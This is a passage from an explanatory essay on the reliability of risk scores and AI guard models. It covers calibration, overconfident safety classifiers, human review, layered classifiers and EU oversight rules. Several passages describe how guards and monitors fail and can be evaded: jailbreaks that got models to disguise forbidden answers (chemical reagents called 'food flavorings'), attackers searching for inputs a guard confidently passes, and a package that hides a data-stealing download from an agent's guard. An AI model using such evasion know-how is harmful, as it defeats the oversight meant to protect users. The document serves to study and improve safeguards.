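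The new model is an improvement, but it has serious limits. At a threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss a very different share of cases. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and when they are included, the model caught only about 42% of cases there.

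### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

AI developers often test guard models on public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guard models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public sources with their accuracy on 145 written for the study. All nine models compared did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

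Some of these drops are due more to the mix of prompts than to the guards. Harmless prompts made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones, and a guard that lets nearly everything through is almost always right about harmless prompts. The accuracy of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but judging from Young's figures, it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detection, catching about 91% of the harmful prompts in the public set and about 30% in the new one.

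The reason is less clear, and Young accepts that it is unproven. The public prompts may have been in the model's training data, in which case its score partly reflected memory. But the new prompts were also of a different kind, and Young wrote them while looking for weaknesses. They show that a guard can fail badly on unfamiliar attacks, but they are a poor guide to how often it would fail in ordinary use.

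### Why a random sample of old cases is a weak test

Developers commonly set aside a random fifth of their records, fit the model to the rest and test it on the part they set aside. This is a good test for overfitting, since a chance pattern in one part of the data is unlikely to recur in the other. But both parts come from the same places and years, and the same people decided whom to investigate and treat. In the asthma example, the patients in the test sample also received intensive care, so 8.2% of them died, as the model predicted. The score would therefore look well calibrated even though it would be dangerous to use.

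Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much testing on randomly selected cases can overstate a classifier's performance. Fomin, who works for a security company, used 18 public datasets to train simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts were selected at random from all the datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. The gap was similar or larger with three other language models. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

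One possible reason for the gap is that many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising a dataset's style without detecting attacks. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUC, so Fomin does not claim that these features caused the gap. Seven standard methods for making a classifier work better on new sources also failed to close the gap.

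Testing on a later period or at another site can reveal more, but only if something relevant has changed.

| Fault | Random sample of the same records | Later period or another site |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting noise | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Distribution shift | Misses it | Reveals it if the new cases differ |
| Selective labels | Misses them | Reveals them only if people there investigate different cases |
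| Treatment that hides risk | Misses it | Reveals it only if doctors there treat patients differently |
| Feedback | Misses it | Reveals it only if the score has not influenced those records |

The intensive care records, which come from one hospital and cover three decades, show both possibilities. A high level of urea, another waste product in the blood, was a strong sign of danger in the oldest set but only a weak one in the newest, so a test on later patients would have exposed a model that relied on it. But the misleading result for sodium appears in all three sets, so a model that rated extreme sodium levels as fairly safe would have passed a test on patients treated many years later.

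A test at several sites can have the same fault at each one. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study counted sepsis only in patients for whom doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a miss at any of them. To find such misses, someone has to examine a random sample of low-scoring cases. A hospital can detect feedback by running a new score without showing it to staff and comparing it with what happens. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

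### What a second scorer would inherit

A second scorer fitted to the same records is likely to avoid some of the first one's overfitting. A different type of model, or one fitted to a different random part of the data, will usually pick up different chance patterns, although both may pick up a strong coincidence in a small sample. The other four faults are in the records or in how they differ from today's cases. In the asthma example, the second model would also estimate a risk of 8.2%. A doctor who saw two low scores might feel more confident about withholding intensive care, even though the second score added no information about the risk without that care.

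Child welfare agencies could easily end up in this position, because newer tools often reuse data from older ones. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) examines a risk assessment from Washington State that more than 30 states adopted. Caseworkers complete it during an investigation, so it has no entries for calls that a hotline screened out. It also contains their impressions of the parents. How well a parent cooperated with the agency was one of the strongest predictors in a model of the overall risk rating. Caseworkers' ratings were often inconsistent with their written notes. In 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the assessment recorded no such risk.

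Developers have since built ratings like these into newer algorithms. If an agency bought two such algorithms from different companies, both would probably give a high score to a parent who had argued with a caseworker, even though neither used the other's score. A second scorer is more likely to correct the first if it uses other evidence, such as outcomes from an agency that investigates different calls.

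## Scores that claim too much certainty

An overconfident scorer, one that reports more certainty than its record justifies, makes mistakes that are harder to find. A person who sees a confidence of 0.99 has little reason to check the verdict, and many systems use the confidence to choose which verdicts people check.

A guard model's confidence in its verdict can differ from its risk score. If the model puts the probability of harm at 0.03, it classifies the case as safe with a confidence of 0.97. For a yes-or-no decision with a threshold of 0.5, the confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the risk score.

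Most guard models are language models, which give a number z to every word that could come next. Researchers take the numbers for "safe" and "unsafe" and convert them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)).

A lead of 3 for "unsafe" gives a probability of 0.95, and a lead of 7 gives 0.999. The formula doesn't ensure that these probabilities match how often the guard is right, so someone has to check them against outcomes.

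### Expected calibration error

The usual check is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a scorer's decisions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin m they compare the average confidence, conf(m), with the share of correct decisions, acc(m). They then average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all N cases:

ECE = Σ (n(m)/N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|.

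Here is an example with 1,000 cases in two bins.

| Cases | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The ECE is 0.084. If the scorer's confidence were accurate, we would expect 40 mistakes in the first bin and 80 in the second. The scorer actually makes 120 and 84, so nearly all the unexpected mistakes are among the verdicts with the highest confidence.

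### What the average hides

The formula uses the size of each gap but ignores its direction, so *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a second scorer gives all 1,000 cases a confidence of 0.75 and gets 85% of them right. Its ECE is 10%, slightly worse than the first scorer's, but its error is all underconfidence and none of its scores are close to certainty.

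The overconfident error rate separates the two scorers. It is the share of all cases that a scorer judges wrongly with a confidence above 90%. The first scorer's rate is 12% if all 800 cases in the first bin are above that level, and the second scorer's rate is zero. Something similar happened in *TSNBench* (2026), a test of language models on computer networking. OpenAI's o3 had the highest ECE of all the models, at 19.5%, but *TSNBench* rates it the safest because it was rarely confident when it was wrong.

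Both measures can look good when harm is rare. If 0.1% of commands are harmful, a guard that gives every command a risk score of 0.001 has an ECE of zero and an overconfident error rate of 0.1%, yet it misses every harmful command. The organisation running it would learn more from the share of harmful commands that the guard passes with high confidence, which here is 100%.

### How reliable guard models' confidence is

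Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) documented the problem in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, testing nine guard models on 12 public datasets. On one set of prompts, several guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for classifying users' prompts and 11.4% for classifying models' responses. Researchers usually regard anything above 10% as poor.

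ECE also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The original Llama Guard, from Meta, had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another that consisted of harmful requests, which suggests that it rated many of them safe with high confidence. A single word could also change its confidence substantially. Llama Guard gave a 76% probability of "safe" to a blank input and 18% to an input containing only the word "unsafe".

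Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 newer guards, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. An ordinary guard predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and estimates how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference:

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

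The probability of harm is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The table shows results for six of the guards. The ranking column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the guard assigned to the correct answer.

| Guard | Ranking (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
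|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard | 90.6% | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1% | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Of the six guards, Qwen3Guard is the best at ranking and has the highest expected calibration error (ECE). Lek and colleagues also found that it made substantially more overconfident errors than LLaDA-Guard. But a guard can be good at both ranking and calibration. WildGuard had the third-lowest ECE of all 13 guards, and the smaller Granite Guardian did badly on both.

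NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost equal ECEs, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times NemoGuard's. A mistake at a confidence of 0.60 adds 0.9 to the log loss total before averaging, one at 0.95 adds 3.0, and one at 0.9999 adds 9.2. An ECE with ten bins puts all mistakes above 0.90 in the same bin, so it barely distinguishes the last two. Llama Guard 4's log loss is worse than the 0.69 that a guard would get by giving every text a probability of 0.5, presumably because it made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence.

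One possible cause is that guards react to fragments of a text. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to the guards a little at a time and recalculated the probability of harm at each step. With ordinary guards, the probability often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appeared, such as a mention of credit card details. With LLaDA-Guard, it rose more gradually.

Lek and colleagues were testing their own model, and its unusual scoring method may not explain the result. They compared the model with a version that uses the same weights to predict the verdict directly, but they compared only classification, not calibration. The model's probabilities may also be inaccurate in use, because the formula assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. On that assumption, a score of s = 3 gives a 95% probability of harm. If only one text in 1,000 is harmful, the same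 score gives about 2%.

### Guards that reason before they decide

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared one of these, GuardReasoner-VL, with his own guard, ResponseGuard, which reads the material once and outputs a probability. The two were about equally good at detecting harmful responses. ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, while 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at zero or one.

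Scores like these leave an operator almost no way to reduce false alarms. Suppose a guard gives a score of almost 1 to 850 of 1,000 harmful responses and to 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its false alarm rate is 5%, and the operator wants 1%. No practical threshold separates the 50 from the 850. The operator could rank them by tiny differences in their scores, but if those differences are random, removing 40 of the 50 false alarms also removes four-fifths of the correct flags, and the detection rate drops from 85% to 17%. In Na's test, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate when he limited false alarms to 1%. Temperature scaling, which spreads scores out by a single factor, would not restore the lost detections, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

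Running the guard again would rarely reveal its doubtful verdicts either. When Na had the guard write its reasoning five times for the same cases, two runs disagreed on only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of cases with images.

Na tested a single reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, and the two guards he compared use different underlying models, so his comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the extreme scores. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of reasoning's effect because it compares classification with and without written reasoning across several models. At a 1% false alarm rate, a safety classifier built on Llama caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

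They also stopped the reasoning after each word and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The probability also rose on average across the cases that the models wrongly flagged. Reasoning still improved overall accuracy, so it may be the better choice where an operator can accept more false alarms. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones.

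### Why rewards for correct verdicts don't teach doubt

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict, and the training program gives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) examines how this training affects a model's confidence. The researchers trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model to answer common-sense questions and to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 500 examples for each task. These are the results for the largest model on the safety task.

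| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.8% | 17.3% |
| Trained on correct labels, without reasoning | 88.1% | 3.9% |
| Trained on rewards, with reasoning | 88.8% | 10.7% |
| Trained on rewards, with a correction for calibration | 88.5% | 7.1% |

The ECE fell from 17.3% to 10.7% after reward training because the model made fewer mistakes, not because it became less confident. A model that is always almost certain has an ECE roughly equal to its error rate, and this model's error rate fell from 18.2% to 11.2%.

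Yaldiz and colleagues ran two experiments to find out why. They first had the untrained models answer each question 64 times. The models gave the decision token (the word or letter that states the verdict) a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of the answers, depending on the model and task. Training by reward makes some of a model's answers more likely than others, but these models produced hardly any moderately confident answers to reinforce.

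The second experiment replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another case that had led to the opposite verdict. The model switched to that verdict between 92% and 100% of the time, and still gave it a probability close to 100%. The probability of the decision token therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a verdict, but is very weak evidence of whether the reasoning is right.

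These experiments show that reward training fails to correct a model that is already overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues also expect it to make a well-calibrated model overconfident, which they have not tested. The expectation is plausible on mathematical grounds. Take a group of cases that look alike to the model, 70% of which are unsafe, and let q be the probability with which it answers "unsafe". Its expected reward is

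0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest when q = 1. Training on correct labels instead minimises the log loss,

−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.7. The reward gives the model a reason to pick the likelier verdict every time, while the log loss gives it a reason to state the true frequency.

The correction in the last row of the table changes only the training of the decision token. The target is still complete certainty when the verdict is right, but it is an even split between the options when the verdict is wrong. This should leave some overconfidence. If the model can't tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones in a group where 70% are right, the average target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, while a calibrated score would be 0.70. This may partly explain why the corrected model still has a higher ECE than the one trained on labels.

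Only the reward-trained models wrote out their reasoning, so comparing them with the label-trained models doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its performance on the test data, which tends to inflate the results. They used one family of fairly small models, so the exact figures may not hold for larger guards, although the argument about rewards doesn't depend on model size.

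### Confident misses never reach a reviewer

People can't review every case, so it is common to refer a case to a person or a stronger model only if the first scorer's confidence is below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.90, the scorer in the first example would refer 200 of its 1,000 cases, including 84 of its 204 mistakes. Even a reviewer who corrected all 84 would lower the overall error rate only from 20.4% to 12.0%, because the other 120 mistakes would not be reviewed. Raising the cut-off above 0.95 would include them, but it would also send all 1,000 cases to review.

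Overconfidence is worse than underconfidence in a safeguard because it keeps the scorer's mistakes away from reviewers, while underconfidence wastes their time. *UniGuard* (2026), a method for training guard models, therefore penalizes overconfidence more heavily by default. Among overconfident mistakes, misses are harder to discover than false alarms. A person whose request the guard wrongly blocks may complain, but a miss can go unnoticed until the harm occurs, and sometimes after that.

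Referring uncertain cases does catch many mistakes. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on sentiment detection, found that the least confident 10% of predictions had a much higher error rate than the rest. For this purpose, the order of the confidence levels matters more than their calibration, so a scorer with a high expected calibration error can still support good referrals if its mistakes tend to have lower confidence than its correct decisions.

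*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested such an arrangement on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. A cheap model, JEV, decided the cases it was confident about and passed the other 31% to OpenAI's GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. JEV made between 12% and 21% of its mistakes with a confidence of at least 0.9. For GPT-6, the more accurate model, the range was 25% to 41%, so replacing a scorer with a more accurate one does not necessarily make the remaining mistakes easier to find.

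Na's figures for ResponseGuard allow a similar estimate for a safeguard. When he set aside the half of cases with the lowest confidence, the error rate in the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% overall. Out of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who checked the 500 with the lowest confidence would see about 144 of the 172 mistakes. The other 28 or so, about one in six, would get through. That is a good result for a well-calibrated guard, but it requires reviewing half of all cases. If a guard's scores were nearly all zero or one, there would be hardly any basis for choosing which half to review.

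Results on ordinary cases may also overstate how well a safeguard works, because attackers can look for inputs that it confidently passes. In tests by Li and colleagues, JEV's confidence was a weaker guide to its mistakes when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. In those cases, a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a correct one 76% of the time, compared with 84% when the two answers had the same style. An attacker who finds a disguise that works can use it repeatedly without any reviewer seeing the attempts. Publishing better-calibrated scores could make such disguises easier to find, so Yaldiz and colleagues suggest keeping the scores internal.

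Checking a random sample of the cases a scorer confidently passes could reveal some of the harmful ones, but the sample must be large when harm is rare. If 50 of 100,000 confidently passed cases are harmful, a reviewer who checks 1,000 at random has about a 61% chance of finding none of them.

### Confidence is not severity

A guard can have high confidence that a command will do trivial damage, or low confidence about whether one will do enormous damage. Referring cases by confidence alone ignores the size of the possible damage. Suppose a guard assesses two commands from a coding agent.

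| Command | Probability of harm | Verdict and confidence | Harm if it goes wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old log files | 0.60 | Unsafe, 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Alter a customer database | 0.03 | Safe, 0.97 | 1,000 | 30 |

A system that refers every verdict scored below 0.90 to a person sends the log files for review but lets the agent alter the database without review. If a review takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm and always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm times its severity exceeds 1. Under that rule, a person should review the database change and not the log files.

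To apply such a policy, someone has to assign a number to severity, because the guard's confidence doesn't measure it. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for online content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They trained a second model to predict whether a language model's verdict was correct, and chose the cut-off for human review by weighing the cost of an undetected mistake against the cost of a reviewer's time. They defined the cost of a mistake as the revenue the business would lose when customers left. They also used the same cost for every mistake, so wrongly allowing a violent threat counted no more than wrongly blocking a joke. A regulator or a victim would probably choose different figures.

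Overconfidence is more dangerous when the guard weighs severity, because the decision then depends on very small probabilities. For the database, a review is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.001. If the guard estimates 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.03, it calculates an expected harm of 0.1 and lets the command run without a review, although the true expected harm is 30.

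## Three proposals for catching wrong scores

When a guard's own score decides whether anyone reviews a command, a wrong score can also prevent the review, so a useful check can't depend on that score. Developers of layered safeguards would have a second scorer judge the case. European Union lawmakers and researchers who study caseworkers want people to have the power to overrule the score. Others would rather repair the scorer and reduce the damage its mistakes can do.

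### Add an independent scorer

Every model has blind spots that come from its inputs, its training data and its design. A second model with different inputs or training should have different blind spots, so it should catch some of what the first one misses. It is also fast enough to check a coding agent that may issue hundreds of commands in an afternoon.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* applies this reasoning to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden help from a model, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Attackers had evaded classifiers that read only the model's answer by getting the model to disguise it, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The new system uses two classifiers. A simple one, called a probe, reads the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a conversation. A larger one reads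 the text of both the request and the answer. Anthropic describes the two as complementary because each seems to detect things that the other can't, and argues that an attacker can manipulate the model's words more easily than its internal computations.

A second scorer can require little extra computation. Anthropic's first set of classifiers added 23.7% to the computation required, and the new system adds about 1%. The probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, and only the conversations it flags go on to the larger classifier. Because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, developers can tolerate more false alarms from the probe. But, like the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode, the larger classifier can't correct the first stage's misses. A developer who wants a second scorer to catch misses has to run it on cases that the first one passed, which takes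 more computation.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wanted a second scorer mainly to prevent false alarms. In January 2025 it said it had started using large language models for a second opinion on some content before taking action against it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when the company was removing millions of items a day. If Meta removes a post only when both systems find a violation, the second system can keep a harmless post from being removed but can't catch a harmful one that the first system missed.

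Meta has since reported that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. These figures are weak evidence that second opinions reduce mistakes, because the company changed several things at once. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds and required several layers of review before some removals. Meta gives no separate figure for the effect of the second opinion. It also took action against less content in a range of policy areas, and a company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals even if its judgement doesn't improve.

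Precision, Meta's term for the share of removals that are correct, avoids that problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide figures of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% by the middle of 2026. Facebook's figure had barely moved, and roughly one in eleven of its removals was still wrong. Precision also doesn't count harmful posts that stay up.

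Meanwhile, language models have taken over much of the work they were supposed to double-check. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a plan to move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the models consistently outperform the company's existing systems in tests. People will still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the most consequential decisions. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says language models have replaced roughly half of human review requests. Meta has told critics that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people. Even if that is right, a model that replaces the reviewer no longer provides a second opinion. Developers also train these models on human reviewers' past decisions, so the models may repeat mistakes that reviewers made consistently.

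### Let people and models review each other

A person can know things that are missing from the records and so unavailable to any model built on them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) makes this argument about the Allegheny child welfare hotline, where the screener hears the caller's account, which the risk tool doesn't receive. The county intended the score to help most when the caller's information is vague or incomplete.

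The tool also estimates only one of the factors that matter in deciding whether to investigate a family. Others are what the caller alleges, whether someone has investigated recently and what resources the agency has. A screener can therefore be right to depart from a correct score. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against measuring trust in a tool by how often people follow it, because a screener may trust the estimate and still decide that something else matters more in a particular case.

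Human reviewers can question what a model predicts as well as whether its prediction is accurate. For example, a supervisor can ask whether a court-ordered removal is a good measure of harm to a child. Comparing the score with that of a second model that also predicts removals can't answer this question. A person can also explain the decision to the family and answer for it.

Risk scores and human reviewers can check each other. In the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a high removal score triggered a supervisor's review of the screener's judgement, and the supervisor could overrule the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues oppose full automation partly because a technical fault had shown some screeners wrong scores, and they report that screeners were less likely to follow those scores.

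The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under the rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in full, a provider must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
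- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch, so a provider could give all these powers to someone who rarely uses them well.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Two colleagues comparing the same poor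 photograph could easily make the same mistake, so the second check may add less than it seems to.

The two-person rule protects only against false matches, because if the system fails to recognise someone, there is no match to verify. The rule also need not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay.

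None of this binds providers yet. A law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date applies to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

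Human review also needs enough reviewers. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, quotes workers who describe "skeleton teams" after layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. A company can officially keep human review while leaving its staff too little time to do it properly.

### Repair the scorer and limit what it may decide

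When a score is wrong, a third group would correct the scorer or take the decision away from it, because an extra layer of checking leaves the original fault in place and may repeat it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes such a fault in the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about holding defendants before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that now use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts there detain too many people.

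To estimate roughly how large the error could be, suppose a tool puts a defendant's risk at 20%, which is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If reoffending is ten times rarer in the local court and nothing else differs, the odds should be about 0.025, which is a risk of 2.4%. A second tool built on the same national records would also give 20%. Adjusting the first tool to the local base rate would remove the error without a second tool.

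More layers also make a system harder to understand. Meta wrote in 2025 that its enforcement systems had become "increasingly complex" and that it was trying to address this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta doesn't blame the bug on extra layers, so the bug shows only that a large enforcement system can fail suddenly.

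Layers of checks may also diffuse responsibility. If a harmful case gets past two scorers and a reviewer, each team can say it relied on the other two. This argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, not a measured effect. An organisation could reduce the problem by naming one person who answers for the final decision.

The simplest way to limit AI agents is to restrict what they can access. An agent with no access to customer data can't leak it, however badly a guard model misjudges the agent's commands. The programmer Simon Willison took this view on his blog in August 2026, when Anthropic made its guard model the default way to approve Claude Code's actions. He would like to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone triggered them in the wrong way.

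Willison's example is a software package that looks harmless but tells users to download some model files before running its tests. The download command starts a second package, which steals all the data it can find. Programmers run commands like this all the time, and the harmful code is in a package the guard hasn't examined. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop such an attack. A second guard that read the same command would have the same difficulty, but one that could inspect the package might do better. The example is therefore mainly evidence against adding a second scorer that has the same inputs as the first.

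Wang and colleagues make a broader case against some automated decisions about people. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an organisation uses the prediction to decide how to treat that person. They examined eight such systems, including the Allegheny tool and COMPAS, for seven recurring flaws. Distribution shift and limited accuracy are two of them. The other five would remain even if a second scorer agreed with every score:

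- A correct prediction may not show what to do. A university may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if the student is leaving because of a move to another city.
- The outcome that a system predicts may be a poor substitute for what matters. ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra medical care, predicts their healthcare costs. Patients with poor access to care can have low costs and serious needs.
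- If harm is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated score generally can't have the same false alarm rate in both.
- People often can't contest a decision, and a proper system of explanations and appeals would use up much of the money that automation saves.
- People can change their answers or behaviour to get a better score. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need to be beaten up to send a message, and it isn't hard to guess the safe answer.

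Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, which reverses the usual burden of proof. They accept that the burden should be lighter when the stakes are low, as with travel advertisements, or when people can go elsewhere. The alternatives they suggest are simpler models under institutional oversight, published categories such as age bands, changes that make the resource less scarce, and partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery would at least make visible the arbitrariness that borderline applicants already face, though Wang and colleagues doubt it would suit bail decisions.

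One reply is that some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues compare these decisions to taking an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues discuss this example and answer that they have found no policy problem that works this way. Detaining a defendant, for instance, may itself change whether that person offends later.

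Wang and colleagues' evidence is uneven across the eight systems. For Velogica, the life insurance tool, it is partial or circumstantial for all seven flaws, which they attribute largely to secrecy and a lack of research. A list of flaws also doesn't show that an alternative would do better. A hotline that stopped using scores would still have to choose which families to investigate, and Wang and colleagues agree that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

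### Where the proposals fit together

An organisation can adopt parts of all three proposals. OpenAI's Codex, for example, combines a sandbox with a separate reviewing agent. Willison prefers isolation but thinks auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions every few steps. Article 14 includes the power not to use a system at all, which limits what the system may decide.

Each proposal offers a different response to the three kinds of fault.

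| Fault | Second scorer | Human review | Repair and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable decision near the threshold | Disagreement can reveal the doubtful case | Facts outside the records may settle it | Collect better evidence, or use a lottery |
| Dependence on past data | Helps if the second scorer uses other data | Helps if the reviewer knows how the records mislead | Change the data or the target |
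| Unjustified certainty | Helps if it also judges cases that the first scorer passed confidently | Helps only if the case reaches a reviewer | Recalibrate, and restrict what a high-confidence score can permit |

The proposals conflict when time or money is short. Having a person inspect every command from a fast agent removes much of the benefit of using it. Money spent on a second model can't also pay for caseworkers or for a study of what happened to the families whose calls a hotline screened out. If Wang and colleagues are right that a particular score should have no role in a decision, a second score that predicts the same outcome should have none either.

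### The questions that divide their supporters

A second scorer helps only if it catches cases that the first one misses. Suppose each misses 100 of 1,000 harmful cases. If their misses are unrelated, about 10 cases will get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, all 100 will get past both, and the second scorer will catch nothing the first one missed. Training the scorers separately doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth, so researchers have to run both on the same harmful cases and count how many both miss. Software engineers faced the same question when they had separate teams write programs for one task.

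Human review depends on whether reviewers can tell wrong scores from right ones. Allegheny's staff rejected 39% of automatic flags in the county's first two years of figures, but that percentage alone doesn't show whether the flags they rejected were wrong. Suppose a tool raises 100 flags, of which 50 are correct, and two reviewers each reject 40.

| | Correct flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Flags that remain | Share of remaining flags correct |
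|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 | 50% |
| Reviewer B | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60 | 75% |

Reviewer A adds no information and discards 20 harmful cases. Reviewer B discards five harmful cases but makes the flags much more reliable.

Psychological research suggests that reviewers may trust a score too much or too little. Besides automation bias, De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing a patient, where the person could in principle check the facts, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. If that pattern holds, programmers who approve an agent's commands would be more likely to trust a wrong score, and hotline screeners would be more likely to reject a correct one.

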